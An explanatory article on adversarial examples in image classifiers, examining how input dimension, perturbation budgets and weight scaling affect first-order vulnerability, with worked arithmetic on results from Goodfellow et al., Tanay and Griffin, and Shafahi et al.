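# Input dimension and first-order adversarial vulnerability

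## Input size, perturbation budgets and gradients

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and returns a label such as "cat" or "seven". Adversarial vulnerability is how easily someone can change that label by altering the numbers slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that long lists make this easy because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Whether and how fast the problem grows with the length of the list depends on what else changes as the list gets longer.

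The input dimension, d, is the number of values in an input. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, has d = 150,528, which is 49 times the CIFAR-10 figure. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and one "level" means 1/255, the step between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image.

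The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total to choose the class. A deep network stacks many such sums in layers, with a nonlinear function between layers. This is most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network outputs one score (or logit) per class and predicts the class with the largest score. For training, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

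Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, require that an adversarial example be close to the original input, that an ideal judge (in practice a person) would put both in the same class, and that the classifier get the original right and the altered input wrong. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists weaker definitions, which require only that the prediction changes, that it differs from the true label of the altered image, or that it differs from the true label of the original. These weaker definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are too small to affect the true label.

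Much of the mathematics concerns the loss rather than the predicted label, because the loss changes smoothly. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines vulnerability as the probability that some permitted change alters the predicted label, and damage as the average rise in loss. The distinction matters because in some of the paper's training runs, the error rate on unseen images kept falling while the loss on those images rose.

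### The first-order rule

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the loss on one image. The input gradient g has d entries, each giving the rate at which the loss changes with one input value. A small perturbation raises the loss by about the sum, over all d input values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping the size of the whole perturbation within a budget ε.

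That size can be measured with different norms. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of its absolute entries, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest absolute entry. An L-infinity budget of ε therefore lets the attacker move every coordinate by up to ε, independently of the others. The best perturbation moves each coordinate the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the total is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Under an L2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points along the gradient, and the total is ε times the gradient's L2 norm.

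To first order, a worst-case perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. This predicted rise is the first-order vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state the rule for a general Lp budget, where the dual norm is Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1. L1 is dual to L-infinity, and L2 is dual to itself.

As an illustrative example in three dimensions, let the gradient be g = (2, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1. The gradient has L1 norm 5 and L2 norm 3. Under the L-infinity budget, the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is 0.1 × 5. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the attacker adds g scaled down to length 0.1, about (0.067, −0.033, 0.067), and the loss rises by 0.3, which is 0.1 × 3. However, the first perturbation is larger, with an L2 length of 0.173. With an L2 budget of 0.173, the second attacker would raise the loss by 0.52,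 slightly more than 0.5.

Random noise is far less effective than either. If a coin toss decides the sign of each 0.1 change, the eight possible outcomes average to zero and only one reaches 0.5. With 3,072 coordinates, the chance of getting every sign right is practically zero.

Real attacks fall slightly short of the rule because pixel values are bounded. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives one-step attacks for both budgets and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1, so a pixel that is already white cannot get whiter. It also uses a third attack, which divides the gradient by its largest entry before multiplying by ε. On the vector above, that gives (0.1, −0.05, 0.1) and a gain of 0.45. This perturbation stays within the L-infinity budget but does not use all of it.

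A more serious limitation is that the gradient changes as the input moves. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, with a different gradient in each linear region. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treated networks as close to linear around an input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that inputs and their sign-perturbed versions lay in different regions, and that the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. The 2019 paper concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. That seems too strong a verdict on the rule itself, since the gradient may change only modestly at each boundary, but the rule does need to be checked for a finite ε.

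Because the gradient changes as the input moves, attackers take small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) typically starts at a random point within the budget, moves each coordinate slightly in the direction of its gradient's sign, clips any coordinate that exceeds the budget, and repeats with a new gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and up to 20 steps of 2 pixel levels within a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10.

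PGD also provides a check on the rule. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several training methods, attacked them with PGD, and plotted vulnerability against the average size of the input gradient. The points fell almost on a single curve, regardless of training method. Other attacks gave different amounts of vulnerability but much the same shape of curve. This is good evidence that gradients explain most of the vulnerability at the budget they used, 0.5% of the pixel range. It is weaker evidence about larger attacks, because that budget is only about 1.3 levels, a sixth of the 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed. The match was also not exact in size. In related experiments, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as in its surroundings, so the rule would predict about half the true rise.

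Even a correct gradient is only a partial measure of vulnerability, because whether a perturbation changes the label depends on the gradient relative to the correct class's initial lead. For example, suppose a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) gives an image a score of 1, and the label changes at zero. To bring the score to zero, an attacker must change every coordinate by 1/5 or use an L2 perturbation of length 1/3. Doubling all the weights doubles both the gradient and the score, so the attacker needs the same perturbation as before. A larger gradient in one network than in another therefore indicates greater vulnerability only if their scores are on similar scales. Experiments that count changed labels avoid this problem.

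In adversarial training, an algorithm such as PGD searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each training image, and the network learns from the altered images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images is equivalent to adding a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The method is still in use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) trains with a budget of 4 levels and compares this with 8, which it describes as common for benchmarks such as CIFAR-10.

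### Comparing budgets between image sizes

A fixed L-infinity budget allows the same change per pixel at every image size, but a fixed L2 budget, spread evenly, allows a smaller change per pixel on a larger image. Changing each of d coordinates by ε gives a perturbation of L2 length ε√d, because the squared length is the sum of d terms equal to ε². To allow the same change per pixel at every size, the L2 budget must grow as the square root of d, and an L1 budget must grow as d. The general formula in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is that an Lp budget should equal the L-infinity budget times d^(1/p).

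The same condition is simpler to state in terms of mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared L2 length of the perturbation divided by d. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure perturbations this way. Letting the L2 budget grow as √d is the same as keeping the MSE constant across image sizes.

The table starts from a change of 8 levels in every value, then shows the effect of applying the CIFAR-10 budget of 1.74 to the other input sizes (author's arithmetic).

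| Image | d | L2 length of an 8-level change everywhere | MSE of that change | Typical change per value if the L2 budget stays at 1.74 | MSE at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.88 | 0.00098 | 15.8 levels | 0.0039 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.00098 | 8 levels | 0.00098 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.00098 | 1.1 levels | 0.00002 |

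At 224 by 224 the fixed budget, spread evenly, barely exceeds the rounding step of the image file. (The attacker may still concentrate it. An L2 budget of 1.74 is enough to turn three black values fully bright and leave everything else alone.)

The choice of perturbation budget can reverse a conclusion about image size. Under the conditions of a theorem by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the L2 norm of a score's gradient in a ReLU network with freshly drawn random weights does not depend on the input dimension d. Suppose this norm is 1. With a fixed L2 budget of 1.74, the attacker can shift the score by 1.74 at both 32 by 32 and 224 by 224, so image size seems not to matter. With a budget of 8 levels per value, the shift is 1.74 at the smaller size and 12.2 at the larger one, seven times as much, although the gradient norm is still 1.

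A theoretical result that doesn't use gradients shows a similar effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for data in a unit cube. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that an image has no adversarial example within L2 distance ε. This bound shrinks as e^(−πε²), with no d in the exponent. But ε² equals d × MSE, so at a constant MSE the bound falls exponentially as d grows. The theorem also assumes a limit on how concentrated each class is, which real images may well not satisfy.

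The main argument for scaling the L2 perturbation budget as √d is that it keeps the ratio of perturbation to image roughly constant. Cropping a natural photograph or lowering its resolution leaves its average squared pixel value roughly unchanged, so the image's L2 norm also scales as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the eye responds roughly to this ratio, though only to within an order of magnitude, since the eye is also more sensitive to some patterns than to others. This is modest support, but there is less for a fixed L2 budget if the question is what a person would fail to notice.

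With scaled budgets, the choice of norm has little effect on first-order vulnerability. Let m be the typical absolute size of a gradient entry. The dual norm of the gradient is then about m × d^(1/q) and the budget is ε × d^(1/p). Because 1/p + 1/q = 1, their product, which measures first-order vulnerability, is about ε × d × m for every p. The effect of input size therefore depends on how m changes with d. If m stays constant, vulnerability grows in proportion to d, as in the 2014 argument. If m shrinks as 1/√d, vulnerability grows as √d. It is independent of d only if m shrinks as 1/d.

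### Three ways to change d

How m behaves depends partly on how researchers enlarge the input, and the methods they have used are easy to confuse.

One way to increase the input size is to replace each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 256 pixels per side this way produces 64 copies of each pixel and raises d from 3,072 to 196,608. This adds no information to the image and leaves the number of directions in which the data vary (their intrinsic dimension) unchanged. The experiment is therefore well controlled, although no camera produces such images. The attacker does gain the ability to change each copy of a pixel separately.

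Downsampling instead starts with large photographs and shrinks them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer this because the subject stays the same at every size and the images remain realistic. But shrinking a photograph removes fine detail such as fur, grain and lettering. If a network trained on the large versions is easier to fool, the extra coordinates may be the cause, or the network may have learned to rely on fine detail that a small perturbation can imitate.

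Added coordinates can also carry no data, such as those in a border that is black in every image. An example in Petersen and Zech shows how these can make a classifier vulnerable. All the data lie on a line, with one class on each side of zero. The classifier puts a little weight on that line and a lot on a perpendicular direction in which the data never vary. It still classifies every data point correctly, so the extra weight causes no errors on the data. With weights of 0.1 on the line and 0.9 on the empty direction, a point at distance 1 from the true boundary is only 0.11 from the classifier's boundary (author's arithmetic). An attacker can reach the classifier's boundary by moving the point almost entirely in the empty direction.

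The case for scaled budgets does not apply to added coordinates that carry no signal, such as a black border. Copying pixels makes the L2 length of an image grow exactly as √d, and this is roughly true for photographs at different resolutions, but a black border adds no length. If an MNIST digit is surrounded with enough black to quadruple d, a fixed change per pixel has twice the L2 length, while the image's signal stays the same. Some of any extra vulnerability then comes from the larger budget, part of which the attacker can use on the border.

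## The sign perturbation of a linear score

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fool deep networks easily because the networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations were based on the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose score is w·x + b for an input x, weights w and a constant b.

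### From pixel precision to a large shift

An 8-bit image file stores each value to the nearest 1/255. If two images differ by less than that in every pixel, the difference is too small for the file to record, so a sensible classifier should give both the same label. The 2014 paper adds the condition that the classes be well separated. This is necessary because a sum over many pixels can reveal a difference that no single pixel shows, such as a slight difference in average brightness across a photograph, which shouldn't decide whether a digit is a 3 or a 7.

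Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, changing each pixel by at most ε. The score shifts by w·η, whatever the image. The gradient of a linear score is w everywhere, so the first-order rule is exact. The score increases most when η = ε × sign(w), which raises it by ε times the L1 norm of w. (The paper gives the perturbation as sign(w) alone, but its result includes the ε.) To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign.

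Goodfellow and colleagues express the result in terms of the input dimension d, which they call n. If the entries of w have average absolute size m, its L1 norm is mn and the shift is εmn. The shift therefore "can grow linearly with n", while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. They liken this to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to whatever aligns with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger. For an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a perturbation of one level per pixel has less than 1% of the image's L2 norm, but every entry has the same sign as the corresponding weight.

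The growth is linear only if m stays constant as n increases, which the phrase "can grow" does not specify. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin state this condition explicitly in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*. They say that small changes per pixel add up to a significant change in high dimension if the average weight is O(1), which means that its size does not depend on n.

### Two rules for the weights

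Suppose first that every weight has absolute size 0.01, whatever the input size, and that the attack changes each input value by one level, ε = 1/255. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so the L1 norm of the weights is 7.84 and the score shifts by about 0.03. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the L1 norm is 1,505 and the shift is 5.9. The shift grows by a factor of 192, the same as the number of input values.

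Suppose instead that every weight has size 1/√d, which is close to the size networks commonly have at the start of training. The weights are then 0.036 for the digit and 0.0026 for the photograph. The L1 norm is d × 1/√d = √d. The shift is therefore 28/255, or about 0.11, for the digit and 388/255, or about 1.5, for the photograph. It still grows, but only by a factor of about 14, the square root of 192.

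The table adds the CIFAR-10 size and, for comparison, the typical effect of random noise that also changes every pixel by one level (author's arithmetic).

| d | Attack, weights of 0.01 | Noise, weights of 0.01 | Attack, weights of 1/√d | Noise, weights of 1/√d | Attack divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.031 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.0039 | 28 |
| 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.0022 | 0.22 | 0.0039 | 55 |
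| 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.0039 | 388 |

The second rule gives the larger shift at the two smaller sizes only because 1/√d is greater than 0.01 when d is below 10,000. The value 0.01 is arbitrary, and a different constant would change the d at which the two rules give equal shifts, but not how fast either shift grows with d.

The 2014 derivation holds for any weights, so neither rule follows from it. How fast the shift grows depends on how initialization and training set those weights.

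### Random noise of the same size

If a separate coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε, the average shift in the score is zero. The variance of the shift is the sum of d variances, one per pixel, each equal to ε² times that pixel's squared weight. The standard deviation, which is the typical size of the shift, is therefore ε times the L2 norm of w.

The attacker's advantage over noise is the L1 norm of w divided by its L2 norm. If all d weights have the same size s, the L1 norm is s × d and the L2 norm is s × √d, so the advantage is √d. Because s cancels, the table needs only one column of ratios for both rules. On the photograph, the sign perturbation moves the score 388 times as far as typical noise does.

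Unequal weights reduce this advantage. In the extreme case, only one weight is nonzero, so a random sign matches the attacker's on the only pixel that matters half the time, and the ratio is 1 at any d. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a general version for noise drawn at random from within the budget in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They asked how large the noise must be to change the label with some small fixed probability, and compared this with the smallest perturbation that changes it. Under an L-infinity budget, the ratio is the L1 norm of the weights divided by their L2 norm, up to constants. For weights that point in a random direction, the ratio of norms approaches 0.8√d as d grows, or about 22 for the digit and 310 for the photograph.

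With an L2 budget the ratio is of order √d for every linear classifier, even one that uses a single pixel. How the weights are spread over pixels doesn't matter here, because rotating the axes leaves L2 length unchanged. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains a proof. A theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) covers an attacker who can search freely within k randomly chosen directions, a case between blind noise and full control. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/k) times the worst-case size. With a random 1% of the directions, the perturbation needs to be only about 10 times as long as the best one, at any input size. At d = 150,528, noise along a single random direction needs to be about 388 times as long.

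Franceschi and colleagues also tested their result. They trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, which it did with 84% accuracy. For each of 1,000 test images, they searched for the noise size at which 1.5% of random draws changed the label. A formula proportional to √d, with one constant fitted to the results, matched the measurements for a range of norms. With the same constant, the formula also matched measurements on 200 images for VGG-19, a deep network that classifies photographs. For L-infinity noise, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.41√d, which is 11 at d = 784 and 158 at d = 150,528 (author's arithmetic).

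The same constant holds for digits and photographs, which is decent evidence that the gap between noise and attack grows as √d, although the data and the classifier changed along with the input size. This doesn't show that attacks get stronger, because the gap would also widen if the attack stayed the same and noise became weaker. With weights of size 1/d, for example, the attack shifts the score by ε at every input size, while typical noise shifts it by ε/√d.

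The contrast also matters for the precision argument. Rounding error in pixel values behaves much like random noise. Franceschi and colleagues found that most photographs kept their VGG-19 label when they stored each value in 3 bits, which allows 8 levels instead of 256. A classifier can therefore give the same label after rounding far coarser than that of an ordinary image file, but a different label after much smaller changes whose signs an attacker chooses.

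### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues began with logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability. The sign perturbation is exactly the worst case for this model. They trained it to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images, and 99% after a sign perturbation with ε = 0.25. To a person, the pattern of signs had no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

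They then used the sign of the loss gradient to attack classifiers with more classes and more layers, and named this the fast gradient sign method. Softmax regression computes one linear score per digit. A maxout network has several layers, and each of its units outputs the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is far from linear because it responds strongly only near certain stored points.

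| Classifier, 2014 | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The budgets are much larger than the precision argument would suggest. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 levels, so a one-level change would have shifted each linear score only a sixty-fourth as far. The paper argues that MNIST pixels are nearly all "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, and that people can still read the altered digits. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it replaces the original premise about discarded precision with one about what people can read. The CIFAR-10 budget of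 0.1 is hard to convert into levels because the images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the budget is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Only the demonstration on GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, used a perturbation at the limit of precision. Its ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network rescales pixel values. The perturbation changed the label, but the paper shows this for only one image and gives no error rate, so it offers the least evidence for the case closest to the original argument.

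Several of the MNIST results do support the claim about linearity, because they change the classifier while holding d at 784 and ε at 0.25. The RBF network made fewer errors than the others, and its confidence on those errors was close to zero. For one digit, the researchers traced the maxout network's ten class scores as they increased ε, and the scores followed visibly piecewise-linear paths. Adversarial training of a maxout network reduced its error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localized. This fits the formula, since a weight vector concentrated on a few pixels has a smaller L1 norm than one with the same L2 norm spread over many.

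Training on noisy images instead made almost no difference. The error under attack was 86.2% when each pixel was randomly changed by ±ε, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that noise has zero average effect on a linear score, so the noisy images are seldom harder than the clean ones and the network learns little from them.

The same results show that input dimension alone doesn't determine vulnerability. Error rates on 784-pixel digits ranged from 17.9% to 99.9% depending on the model and its training. No experiment in the paper varied only d. The budgets fall from 0.25 on digits to 0.1 on small photographs and 0.007 on the GoogLeNet example, which appears to match the predicted trend, but the tasks, networks and pixel scales also changed, and the researchers chose these budgets rather than searching for the smallest ones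 that worked.

Later networks have the vulnerability too. Bastounis and colleagues write that experiments suggest it is present in all convolutional networks and affects almost any image. It is now far better established than in 2014, but these experiments don't show that input size causes it.

### The shift and the size of the score

A shift changes the label only if it is larger than the absolute score, so the attacker needs an ε of at least that value divided by the L1 norm of w. If the score is 1 at both input sizes and the weights have size 0.01, the attacker needs about 33 levels per pixel on the digit and a sixth of a level on the photograph. With weights of size 1/√d, the attacker needs about 9 levels and two-thirds of a level (author's arithmetic).

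The 2014 paper gives no measurements to support the assumption that the score stays at 1. Its error rates allow only an indirect comparison of the shift with the score. Logistic regression got 99% of the attacked digits wrong, so the shift must have exceeded the score on nearly every digit the model had classified correctly before the attack. This result is for one input size and a budget of 64 levels.

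Petersen and Zech scale the sign perturbation so that it negates the score. This requires changing each pixel by twice the absolute score divided by the L1 norm of w. The absolute score |w·x| is at most the L2 norm of w times the L2 norm of x. For weights in a random direction, the L1 norm is far larger than the L2 norm when d is large. They conclude that the required change is probably small in high dimension if the input has a moderate L2 norm.

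That condition matters a great deal for images, because their L2 norm grows with dimension. With a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, an image has L2 norm 14 at d = 784 and 194 at d = 150,528. This growth cancels the growth in the ratio of L1 to L2, so the upper limit on the required change is about 1.25 at both sizes. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 guarantees nothing about how small the required change is.

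The limit is pessimistic when the weights are unrelated to the image. If each weight has size 1/√d and a random sign, the typical score for such an image is about 0.5 at any d, ignoring the constant b (author's arithmetic). A one-level attack shifts the score by 0.11 on the digit, which is usually too little, and by 1.5 on the photograph, which is usually more than enough. The 2014 argument therefore holds for random weights, with the shift growing as the square root of d. But training aligns the weights with the data, and the score may then grow as fast as the shift. In that case, a larger input is no easier to attack.

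## Enlarged handwritten digits: the objection that size changes nothing

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that a linear classifier's score grows as fast as the shift, and rejected the 2014 argument partly for that reason.

### The ratio of shift to score

The score w·x and the shift w·η are both sums over d pixels. Tanay and Griffin reason that if the weights and the pixel values keep their distributions as d increases, both sums grow linearly and their ratio stays constant. For example, suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01 and the average product of a weight and its pixel is 0.002. The score is then 0.002d, and a sign perturbation of size ε shifts it by 0.01εd. The attacker needs ε = 0.2 to cancel the score, whether the image has 784 values or 150,528.

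The condition must also require that the weights and pixels keep the same relationship to each other. Random weights lack this relationship, which is why the shift outgrew the score in the earlier example with weights of size 1/√d. The objection therefore applies to weights that training has aligned with the classes.

Tanay and Griffin tested it on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), whose training favours a wide gap between the classes and penalizes large weights. They trained one SVM on the original digits and another on digits enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. They enlarged the digits by linear interpolation, which gives new pixels values between those of their neighbours, and added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. The attack moved every test digit the same L2 distance along the weight vector, far enough to put 99% of the digits on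 the wrong side of the decision boundary.

| | 28 × 28 | 200 × 200 |
|---|---|---|
| d | 784 | 40,000 |
| Error on clean digits | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| L2 length that fools 99% | 4.6 | 31 |
| Root-mean-square change per pixel (author's arithmetic) | 0.164 | 0.155 |

The change per pixel is about 0.16 in both cases, or roughly 40 levels. If it had been exactly constant, the longer perturbation would have measured 32.9 rather than 31. The two weight vectors also looked alike, and both resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. This is only one task at two sizes, but it does show that d can increase 51-fold without making a linear classifier noticeably easier to fool. (Under a fixed L2 budget, the larger classifier would even have seemed far more robust, since it took a perturbation nearly seven times as long to fool it.)

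### Copied pixels and the smallest-norm classifier

The result is easy to derive if the enlargement copies each pixel exactly instead of interpolating (author's derivation). Suppose each pixel has k copies, and the original classifier gave pixel i the weight wᵢ. All k copies have the same value in a clean image, so only the sum of their weights affects the score. Any way of dividing wᵢ among the copies therefore leaves every clean image's score unchanged.

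Dividing wᵢ equally among the k copies, so that each gets wᵢ/k, gives the smallest L2 norm. SVM training favors this division because it penalizes the squared L2 norm of the weights. Together the copies contribute k × |wᵢ|/k = |wᵢ| to the L1 norm, the same as the single pixel did. The L1 norm is therefore unchanged, and so is the shift in the score, which is ε times the L1 norm. Since the score itself is also unchanged, the attacker needs the same ε at both sizes.

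The L2 norm, however, falls by a factor of √k, because the k copies of each pixel together contribute k × (wᵢ/k)² = wᵢ²/k to its square. An L2 attacker therefore needs a perturbation √k times as long. For the enlargement from 28 to 200 pixels per side, √k is 7.1, and the measured ratio was 6.7.

Under an L-infinity budget, the division doesn't have to be equal, as long as copies of the same pixel don't get weights of opposite sign. Suppose a pixel with weight 0.4 is replaced by four copies. Weights of 0.1 on each copy have an L1 norm of 0.4. Weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.4 also sum to 0.4, so clean images get exactly the same scores, but the L1 norm is 1.8. An attacker can then push the copies in different directions and shift the score 4.5 times as far. Clean training images can't distinguish the two classifiers, so which one is learned depends on the training method.

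### What the objection requires

The copies of a pixel all carry the same signal at full strength, but additional inputs can instead each carry a weak signal. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) analyses a linear model that predicts a number y from d weak features. With the scaling that matches the paper's stated results, each feature is y/√d plus random noise with standard deviation 1/√d. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√d, and its average squared error is 1/d, which falls towards zero as features are added. But the L1 norm of its weights is √d, so a sign perturbation with ε = 0.01 shifts the prediction by 0.1 at d = 100 and by 1 at d = 10,000, which is as large as a typical y.

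The signal does add up across features in this example, but each feature shrinks as the number of features grows, so a fixed ε becomes large in comparison. If every feature were y plus noise with standard deviation 1, weights of 1/d would give the same error of 1/d with an L1 norm of 1, and the shift would be ε at any d (author's arithmetic). Pixels in a photograph don't get dimmer as the resolution rises, which supports Tanay and Griffin's argument, but the part of each pixel's value that helps identify the object might still become smaller.

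A preference for small weights does not guarantee a constant L1 norm either. Ribeiro and Schön also studied models with more features than training examples, where they chose the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. As they added features, the L2 norm fell but the L1 norm did not. In one of their simulations, larger models withstood L2 attacks better and L-infinity attacks worse, while their error on clean data kept falling. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) describes a case where extra features make a smallest-norm model more robust. However, the paper's upper limit on the damage from an L-infinity attack grows as √d for the model with the smallest L2 norm. This limit doesn't prove that the damage grows, but the simulations show that it can. Copied pixels are therefore an especially favourable case for the objection.

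The strength of the penalty also matters, even when d is fixed. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on the 28 by 28 digits (d = 784) with seven penalty strengths, and measured the angle between each weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest penalty and 83 degrees with the weakest. If the boundary passes midway between the two averages, their distance from it is proportional to the cosine of this angle, so the boundary is about eight times closer to them with the weakest penalty than with the strongest (author's arithmetic).

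When each pixel is replaced by k copies, the same function has a squared L2 norm k times smaller, so an unchanged penalty setting restrains it k times less. An SVM trained on digits enlarged this way to 200 by 200 would behave like one trained on the original digits with a penalty 51 times weaker (author's derivation). Someone who enlarged the images without adjusting the setting could easily find that vulnerability increased and wrongly attribute the increase to the input dimension d.

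The penalty must also apply to the weights on the original pixels. In another test, Tanay and Griffin first whitened the digits, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. The SVM then misclassified 1.5% of clean digits, fewer than the 2.7% in the size comparison, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Whitening had enormously magnified directions in which the digits barely vary, some of which contained only numerical error. A small weight after whitening therefore corresponded to a huge weight on the original pixels.

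Every copy of a pixel in an enlarged image carries the signal that the objection requires, but training may not spread a deep network's weight evenly over the copies. The weights start at random, and some of that randomness can survive training. The architecture also affects which solution training finds. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows this for two-layer linear convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights across the input and have no nonlinear functions. The whole network computes a linear score, but gradient descent favours weights whose Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that make up the weight pattern, have the smallest L1 norm. An SVM would choose the weights with the smallest L2 norm over pixels. The convolutional solution is the most robust one for a budget on the perturbation's Fourier coefficients, but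 not necessarily for a budget on each pixel.

### A limit that applies to every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier for images in a unit cube with one dimension per pixel. Each class has a probability density, and U is the maximum of that density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and a class confined to a small part of it has a much larger U.

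Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw an image from that class at random. With probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

either the classifier already gets the image wrong or some perturbation of L2 length at most ε changes its label. (The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but the paper's own lemma leads to π, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also use.)

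In the proof, the points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube's volume. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point is close to any set that large, whatever its shape. Only the points farther than ε from that set are safe, and their total volume is at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). The density of the class is at most U, so the chance that an image from the class is safe is at most U times that volume.

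For evenly spread data (U = 1) and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% at every d. A perturbation of length 1 amounts to 9 levels per pixel at d = 784 and two-thirds of a level at d = 150,528 (author's arithmetic). No training method could avoid this bound, because the theorem covers every classifier, including one that labels all clean images correctly.

The density term can remove the effect completely. Suppose every pixel of a class stays within half of its range. The class then fills at most 2^(−d) of the cube, so U is at least 2^d. The bound is uninformative until ε reaches about 0.47√d. At any d, this is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.47, nearly the whole width of the permitted range. More generally, if U grows as e^(ad) for a constant a, the bound is informative only when the MSE exceeds a/π, however large the image (author's derivation). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues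 make the same point about classes concentrated in exponentially small volumes, and report that photographs behave this way.

The theorem is also weak for the sign perturbation of the 2014 argument. For an L-infinity budget it gives the same formula as for L2, and at 8 levels per pixel the result is below zero even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues explain that this is close to the best possible guarantee on the cube. For example, if a classifier uses only one pixel and divides the cube where that pixel equals 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can change the label only of images where that pixel is already within 8 levels of 0.5 (author's example).

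### Deep networks on copied digits

To test how the input dimension d affects adversarial vulnerability when the task stays the same, Shafahi and colleagues replaced each MNIST pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They changed only the fully connected part of the network to fit the larger input, and measured perturbations by their L2 norm.

With ordinary training, the networks for enlarged digits were far easier to fool, whereas fooling the SVM took a much longer L2 perturbation after enlargement. With adversarial training, the networks for enlarged digits were instead harder to fool. The curve showing the share of fooled digits against ε was twice as wide for 56 by 56 images as for 28 by 28, and twice as wide again for 112 by 112. Since the L2 length of a fixed change per pixel also doubles at each step, these networks tolerated about the same change per pixel at all three sizes.

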